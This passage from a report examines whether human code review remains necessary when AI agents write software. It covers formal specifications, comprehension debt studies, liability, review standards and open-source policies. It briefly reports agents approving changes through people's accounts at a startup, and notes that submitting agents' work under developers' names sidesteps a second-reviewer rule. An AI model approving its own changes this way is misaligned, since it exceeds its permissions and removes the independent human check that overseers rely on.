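A proof also depends on assumptions about the program's surroundings. Tolmach and Klaus give the example of a queue that several parts of a program use at once. To prove that it works, someone first has to decide which operations happen in a single step and whether the computer can run out of memory. A faulty memory chip can also make a verified program go wrong. If a payment program relies on a bank's service, the proof depends on an assumption about how the service replies. If the bank later changes those replies, the proof checker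 will still accept the proof.

Keles argues that correctness is harder to define the closer software is to its users, and compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat. No formula describes a comfortable seat. A proof could show that one button never covers another, but not that people understand what the buttons do.

### Testing the specification

Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, asks who tests the specifications when nobody has a correct one to compare them with. The simplest test is to check whether a specification rejects wrong answers, such as 1,000, 0 and 0 for the restaurant bill. *SpecRL* (2026) has a model invent plausible wrong answers and scores each specification by the share it rejects. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026) describes mutation testing for specifications, which plants a fault that should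 make the proof fail.

A team can test a specification on sample answers before anyone writes the program. Such tests can find weaknesses that people miss. In one example from Lahiri, expert reviewers had labelled a Dafny specification "strong", but automatic checks showed that it was incomplete.

A good score gives only limited assurance. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) points out that catching a faulty program shows only that the specification rejects at least one of the program's wrong outputs. Some scores also include unearned credit. *Spec-Harness* found that an empty specification scored 0.09 on a common measure because the verifier couldn't prove an unrelated check in one of the altered programs.

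Another method is to have different models write and criticise specifications. Claude's analysis of the CLEVER benchmark found 81 faulty problems, 80 because of the specification and one because of a helper function. Between them, GPT-5.4 and Kimi faulted the specification in 77 of these. They also faulted it in 8 of the 80 problems that Claude judged sound, although 5 of those 8 had ambiguous descriptions.

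A critic is more convincing if it has to prove its objection. Ye and colleagues let agents submit a proof that no program can meet a specification, or that the reference program violates it. These proofs exposed several errors that manual review had missed. Unproven opinions are less reliable. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study of Verus specifications in which AI judges missed a quarter of the failures.

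Models can also translate a specification back into plain language. According to Socket's *claimcheck* page, the tool has one model translate a Dafny lemma into English without seeing the original requirement, and another compare the translation with that requirement. For the first bill-splitting specification, the translation might be "the shares add up to the total". Comparing that with the request to split the bill equally should reveal that nothing in the specification requires equal shares. *New open tool*, by claimcheck's makers, calls such differences the "intent gap". But if the request never mentioned the odd cent, the comparison can't reveal a problem with how the specification handles it.

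### Whether specifications are easier to read than code

Specifications are much shorter than proofs, but not always much shorter than programs:

| Project | Program | Specification |
|---|---|---|
| Bill splitting, with fair shares | 5 lines | 4 conditions and a definition of `Sum` |
| seL4 operating system core | 8,700 lines of C | About 4,900 lines of Isabelle |
| *Vero*'s 43 projects | 743 functions | 2,705 separate statements |
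| lean-zip's compression and decompression | Several modules | A main theorem of 4 lines |

*seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009) gives the figure for seL4's specification. At 200 lines an hour, reading the specification would take about 25 hours, compared with 44 for the code. That saves less than half the time, even if people can read Isabelle as fast as C. In *Vero*, a reviewer would have to read more than three statements for every function.

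Even in the best case, the lean-zip theorem, a reader still has to notice what the proof leaves out. The theorem guarantees that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte restores the original. It doesn't require the compressed data to be smaller, so a program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy it.

Each line of a specification also needs more care than a line of code. A misplaced "and" can make a specification meaningless, and it may not be possible to run it like a program. Experts wrote the specifications in CLEVER, and half had flaws. *ProofStudio* (Nagashima, 2026) argues that engineers will need to learn to read formal statements even if AI writes all the proofs. One of its examples is sorting, where the specification must require both that the result is in order and that every item is still there. Without the second requirement, a program that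 always returned an empty list would meet the specification.

The main saving is that people don't have to reread the specification each time an agent rewrites the code. Some specifications also cover many programs. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a project that translated code from Rocq to Lean. People defined once what counts as a correct translation, and software then generated the specification for each piece.

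People don't save time this way on new features. If a change lets diners pay different shares, the old postcondition is wrong and someone has to write and read a new one. So the time people spend on specifications depends on how often a program's intended behaviour changes, while the time they spend on code review also depends on how much code the agents produce.

### Where a proof could replace reading

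| Software | What a proof can establish | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Compression library | Decompressing restores the original data | Whether it is fast and makes files small enough |
| Rewrite of an old component | It gives the same results as the original | Whether the original was right |
| Program that opens files from strangers | It never crashes on files up to a certain size | Whether it reads them correctly |
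| Bill splitting | The shares add up and differ by at most a cent | Who pays the odd cent |
| Payment page | The amount shown is the amount charged | Whether customers understand the page |

Proofs could replace most code reading for the first two kinds of software, if the specification also limits what the program can access and tests cover its speed. The same applies to small functions such as bill splitting, once people have agreed on the rules. For a program that opens untrusted files, a proof that it can't crash removes one important reason to read the code, but reviewers or tests still have to check the results.

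Agents can't yet supply every proof, even with a good specification. The best agent in *Vero* completed 27 of the 43 projects, and all the agents failed on 10. The hardest specifications mostly concerned rules that several parts of a program had to follow jointly. Human reviewers also find such rules hard to check from a few changed lines.

No adequate specification exists for the payment page as a whole. A team can prove that the page follows individual rules, and Keles wants people to name those rules instead of calling a product "formally verified". Neither proving the rules nor reading the code would show whether customers understand the page, so someone has to watch them use it.

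## Knowledge, responsibility and the rules that require a human reviewer

When a colleague reviews a change, they learn how that part of the program works, and someone other than the author has agreed to the change. A team that stopped reading code would lose both benefits, even if tests, AI reviewers and proofs caught every fault. Osmani points out that teams learned how a system fits together as an unplanned side effect of reading each other's changes. Some standards also require a second person, for reasons beyond finding bugs.

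### How shallow reading could feed on itself

Comprehension debt, which some writers call cognitive debt, is the growing gap between the code a team runs and the code its members understand. Programmers have always had some, because they use libraries they have never read. Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues reviewed 76 blog posts, articles and other sources on the subject in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026). They argue that a gap in one person's knowledge does little harm as long as a colleague can fill it, but becomes a problem when nobody on the team can.

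Agarwal and colleagues, whose GitHub figures appeared earlier, also built a theory of how the debt grows. They collected 38,709 articles and Reddit threads, and had a language model label the claims in 3,100 of them. From these claims they worked out a network of 26 factors and 67 links between them. One group of links forms a loop:

1. Agents produce more changes, so each reviewer has more to read.
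2. Reviewers skim, especially when the code looks polished.
3. They no longer form a picture of how the code works, so comprehension debt grows.
4. They are then worse at judging the next change to the same code.

Suppose a reviewer skims the change that assigns leftover cents in the bill-splitting program. Six months later, an agent changes the program to sort the diners by customer number. The reviewer would think the sort was harmless, because they hadn't read the first change closely enough to learn that the order of the diners decides who pays the extra cent.

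The theory also holds that people who write less code get less practice at spotting what is wrong with it, and that juniors whose changes get only a quick look learn less from their seniors. Teams that review plans instead of code also face a risk under the theory, because reviewers who concentrate on the purpose of a change can build up comprehension debt even if they pay close attention.

All of this comes from what people wrote online. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that early adopters and vendors wrote a disproportionate share of it and that language models may have written some. They call the theory a proposal that still needs testing.

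### What experiments have found

Researchers have tested several times whether people understand code less well when AI writes it. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) had 35 students, academics and professional developers write one short Java method by hand and another with a language model's help. For a third method, participants read only the description. The experimenter then planted four or five faults in each piece of code, and participants looked for them.

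| Code | Planted faults found | Average time spent | Wrong reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s | 2.4% |
| Written with a model | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s | 3.4% |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s | 12.7% |

People who had used the model kept about 60 percent of the advantage that authors had over strangers. They also finished the programming task in 14.5 minutes on average, compared with almost 25 for those who wrote the code by hand. Saving ten minutes seems worth an extra half-minute of checking and a few more missed faults, at least for one short method on the same day.

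The experiment measures familiarity with the code better than it measures the ability to review it. Participants had worked with a version that passed the tests before anyone planted the faults, and they said they found 59 percent of the faults in their own code by remembering the original. Reviewers can't use this method to find a mistake that an agent made in the first version.

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested a larger task, asking 54 computer science students to build a website for a variant of tic-tac-toe. One group had an agent that edited the files. The other had a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets, so students had to write or adapt the code themselves. Students with the agent built more accurate sites in less time but scored much lower on questions about their own code.

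All the students then had to extend their site without the agent. Those who had used it earlier did slightly better because they started from better code, but they did worse once the researchers adjusted for the quality of the first version. Students who pasted the task into the prompt or automatically accepted every edit tended to understand least.

Two other studies suggest the same. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students with AI assistance got better marks for their programs, but only 48 percent could accurately recall a line of their code right afterwards, compared with 85 percent of those who worked without it. Recalling a line is a crude test of understanding, however. In *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025), by Qiao, Shihab and colleagues, students modified existing programs with GitHub Copilot, and finishing the task did not reliably indicate that they understood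 the code. Those who understood it better had repeatedly inspected and revised their code.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports the best-known experiment on skill, in which 52 mostly junior engineers learned an unfamiliar Python library with or without AI. According to Anthropic, which ran the trial, the AI group wasn't significantly faster and scored 17 percent lower on a quiz about ideas they had used minutes before. InfoQ (2026) reports that people who asked the AI about concepts scored 65 percent or higher, while those who had it write the code scored below 40 percent. But participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked about concepts may already have been keener to learn.

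Results from other subjects are mixed. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial with 211 people in which access to an assistant raised scores on a later test without AI by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain lasted a week, and it was concentrated among people who asked for explanations. In other trials, with 1,222 people in total, AI help lowered later unaided performance, mainly among those who asked for solutions.

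There is reasonable evidence that people who have AI write their code learn less about it. There is also good evidence that familiarity with code helps reviewers, both from the bottom row of the table and from the earlier finding at Microsoft that a reviewer's comments became twice as useful by the third review of the same code. Evidence for the rest of the loop is thinner. The experiments compare writing code with prompting for it. None compares teams that review each other's changes with teams that don't, and none lasts long enough to show whether experienced reviewers lose their skill.

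The debt may also matter less if agents can do the later work. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) quotes a developer whose team can't understand the code when a bug appears, so they have an AI find and fix it and then rerun the tests. The study describes this as bypassing the debt instead of repaying it. As agents improve, such a team could go a long time without trouble, but if an agent couldn't find a fault, people would have to learn the code during an outage.

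### Explanations, pairing and agreement between people

Monperrus would replace this learning with pair programming, mentoring and explanations written by agents. There is some evidence that developers turn to AI for explanations. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) studied junior developers, and in 12 of 13 accounts, they now took questions about syntax or which library to use to AI. They still asked seniors about project conventions, business rules and system design.

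People don't necessarily learn from the explanations available to them. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), people answered questions about short pieces of code with and without AI assistance. The assistance didn't improve their answers. With it, they reacted 11.2 percent more slowly in a side task that measured mental workload, although they didn't report that the work was harder. AI assistance might help more with a large, unfamiliar program.

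In *Code review as human alignment, in the era of LLMs*, the programmer ezyang, who works on the machine-learning library PyTorch, gives a reason for review that better explanations don't remove. ezyang comments on code to get the colleague who ran the agent to agree about how the system should work, as well as to get the code fixed. Comments meant only to fix the code could go straight to the agent, and agents have become much better at fixing what a reviewer points out since the post appeared in December 2025.

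The post's example is code that guards against things that can't happen. Suppose an agent adds a check for zero diners to every function in the bill-splitting program, although the first screen already rejects zero. The extra checks are easy to delete, but the reviewer's comment matters because the colleague learns that the first screen is supposed to enforce this rule and can then tell agents so. On this view, authors should fix mechanical problems before asking for a review, and the team's job is to maintain a shared idea of what the system should do.

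One of ezyang's reasons was that models have no memory and must rediscover the system each time. A commenter replied that instruction and memory files already partly made up for this. Such a file can record that the first screen rejects zero, and every later agent can read it. But people first have to agree on what the file should say, which they could do as easily in a design meeting as in a code review.

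Time needn't be the obstacle. Ten developers who each review for the Google average of 3.2 hours a week spend 32 hours in total, while a weekly one-hour session in which all ten go through the most important changes would take 10. Tavantzis and colleagues also found practitioners proposing "comprehension gates", which make understanding a condition for going ahead. The weakness of all these substitutes is that a busy team can cancel them without breaking anything, whereas a required review blocks the merge until somebody does it.

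### Who answers for code that nobody read

The team at StrongDM, a security company, stopped reading its code. Stanford Law School's analysis of the company names three parties that might be liable if an error no person had seen let an intruder in: the engineers who designed the process, the company that provided the AI model and the company that sold the product. The analysis argues that product liability, professional licensing and warranties all developed on the assumption that somebody had looked at the work.

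Ending human review probably wouldn't change whom customers sue over faulty software, which is usually the company that sold it. Software companies have always sold products with faults that no reviewer noticed, and a customer who sues over one doesn't normally have to find out who approved the code. The argument over whether the company took enough care may change, though. A company whose engineers reviewed the code can cite that review in its defense. One that skipped human review would have to convince a court that its tests and AI reviewers were a reasonable substitute, with no industry standard to measure them against.

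Customers have the same difficulty before they buy. StrongDM could truthfully tell them that agents wrote its software and other agents tested it against copies of outside services, but few buyers or auditors could tell whether that was adequate. Contracts for AI-built products still use the standard clauses that offer the software "as is" and limit what the seller has to pay. The analysis suggests that a confident company could instead offer a warranty based on its test results, but would probably meet resistance. Insurers have no experience of pricing such a promise, and investors would see it as taking on liability voluntarily.

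Whoever is responsible for code has to explain and fix its failures as well as pay for the damage. According to the Stanford analysis, the greater danger is that when unread code fails, there may be nobody left who can work out why, even though such code may well have fewer faults. A named approver doesn't help with this unless that person understood the change. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, reviewers wanted an identifiable person who would look after the code once it was merged, not just an author willing to submit it.

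### What the standards say

The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), known as PCI DSS, requires companies that handle payment cards to review the software they write or commission. But the text reproduced by WithPCI allows the review to be manual, automated or a combination of the two.

The conditions are stricter for manual review than for automated review. According to WithPCI's *6.2.3.1 If manual code reviews are performed for bespoke and custom software*, a manual reviewer must know about secure coding and must not be the code's author, and management must approve the change before release. A company that uses only automated review doesn't have to meet this requirement.

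In AI principles separate from its standard, the PCI Security Standards Council says that AI systems may write, test and deploy software, but that a person should oversee the whole process and be responsible for it. That person doesn't have to read each change. The Council could still revise the wording of the standard. It invited comments on the current version in June and July 2026, according to Bright Defense's *PCI DSS v4.0.1 Sets New Baseline For Cardholder Data Security*.

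SLSA, a voluntary framework for protecting software from tampering, has stricter *Source* requirements. Its highest level for source code requires two "trusted persons" to agree to every change to a protected version. It defines a trusted person as a human, so an AI reviewer doesn't count. The rule is mainly meant to stop one person from secretly making a malicious change. If the author edits the change during the review, the reviewers have to approve the final version too.

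The rule requires one other person to review a change that a developer submits, but two people if an agent submits the same change from its own account, because the agent isn't a trusted person. Developers therefore save a colleague's time by submitting agents' work under their own names.

SLSA lets an organisation exempt a "trusted robot", such as a program that updates version numbers. The robot must act only in defined situations, and the organisation must prevent any single person from changing its identity or code. A general coding agent fits these conditions poorly, even if nobody can change its code, because one person's prompt can make it write almost anything.

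Standards for aircraft and medical devices leave more room for automated checks. DO-178C, which aviation regulators accept for software on aircraft, requires someone other than the author to check the most critical code, but allows a tool to do an equivalent check instead. The developer may then have to show that the tool is reliable, which would be hard if the tool is a language model whose answers vary. IEC 62304, for medical device software, requires manufacturers to verify the individual units of all but the lowest-risk software, and lets them choose the method.

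The Sarbanes–Oxley Act requires a company's management to assess its controls over financial reporting. The Act doesn't mention code review, but companies often meet this requirement partly by ensuring that no one person can both write and release a change to a financial system. Whether an AI reviewer could be the second party depends on what the company and its auditors accept. Meta's RADAR sends code covered by the Act to a person.

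### How open-source projects have responded

Open-source maintainers face a different problem, because strangers can send them as many changes as they like. According to Treude and Baltes, the project behind Ghostty, a program for typing commands, now automatically closes pull requests from anyone a maintainer hasn't vouched for. According to the commit that introduced the policy, agents had removed the "natural effort-based backpressure" that used to limit careless contributions. Writing a change once took long enough to discourage people who didn't care about the project.

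Other projects ask for different things:

- The Linux kernel wants an "Assisted-by" tag on contributions made with AI tools. The tag tells reviewers what they are looking at but doesn't require them to read more closely.
- LLVM uses the same tag and bans agents that act in its spaces without a person's approval.
- Rust accepts model-written changes only if the contributor discloses them and has arranged them in advance. They must also be noncritical, well tested and well reviewed, and reviewers may close any that break the rules without giving a reason.
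- Ladybird, a web browser, accepts code only from its own maintainers.
- OpenAI's Codex project takes no outside code either. It explains that writing the code is fairly easy with Codex itself.

Of the responses that Treude and Baltes reviewed, projects had most often adopted restrictions on who may contribute. Such rules are still uncommon. Rahman and colleagues cite a study of the 1,000 most-starred projects on GitHub, of which 118 had a policy on AI. Of these policies, 78 percent permitted AI-assisted contributions, 51 percent required disclosure and 74 percent required human involvement. About 87 of the 1,000 projects therefore had a written rule requiring human involvement, which can mean less than an independent review.

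A project that closes to outsiders loses little code but many contributors. Rahman and colleagues cite an older study in which casual contributors made up 49 percent of the contributors to popular projects but wrote under 2 percent of the commits (saved sets of changes). Some maintainers start as casual contributors, and project owners have often judged newcomers by their visible work. If a project stops accepting that work, it needs another way to find new maintainers.

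Some evidence suggests that milder policies help. Rahman and colleagues report that projects with explicit AI policies had more disclosure and fuller discussion in reviews. However, projects that already took review seriously may be more likely to write such policies.

### Approval without reading

A rule can require a person to approve a change but can't easily make that person read it. Suppose ten developers have their 32 hours a week for review and, thanks to agents, their output rises from 100 changes a week to 1,000:

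| Changes per week | Changes a person must approve | Time for each | Lines read at 200 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | All | 19 minutes | 64 |
| 1,000 | All | 1.9 minutes | 6 |
| 1,000 | The riskiest 100 | 19 minutes | 64 |

In the middle row, a human still approves every change, but the team's reviewers could read only about a quarter of a 24-line change, the typical size at Google. The team could spend more hours on review or merge fewer changes. If it does neither, the rule requiring human approval ensures little more than a signature. In the bottom row, humans approve far fewer changes but review them much better.

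Agarwal and colleagues' theory includes the same choice, and predicts that sending only important changes to human reviewers will shorten delays, while sending every change will lengthen them. It also predicts that people will review more carefully if their team holds them responsible for the result and doesn't accept "the AI did it" as an excuse. Nobody has tested either prediction, and the rising approval rates described earlier are a reason to doubt that a formal duty is enough to make people review carefully.

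Even a hasty approval gives some protection against deliberate harm. Under SLSA's rule, an attacker who takes over one developer's account or agent still can't merge a change without involving someone else. This protection disappears if agents can approve changes through people's accounts, as they did at the financial technology startup mentioned earlier. It is also weak against malicious code that looks ordinary, since a reviewer who spends two minutes on a change is unlikely to notice it.

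The standards will therefore do less to keep people reading code than their wording suggests. PCI DSS already lets a company use machines for the review, and SLSA keeps two people involved but has no rule on how closely they must look. Restrictions like Ghostty's and Rust's are more likely to preserve careful reading, because they reduce the number of changes that reach a reviewer. Companies could similarly limit how many changes each developer's agents may submit, but they would lose some of the speed they bought the agents for.

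A company could also test whether reviewers understand the changes they approve. Balepur and colleagues had a language model write questions about each student's own code, such as what a function was for and what would happen if it changed. Asking a reviewer two or three such questions about a random sample of changes would take a few minutes, and someone who had approved the code without reading it would struggle to answer.
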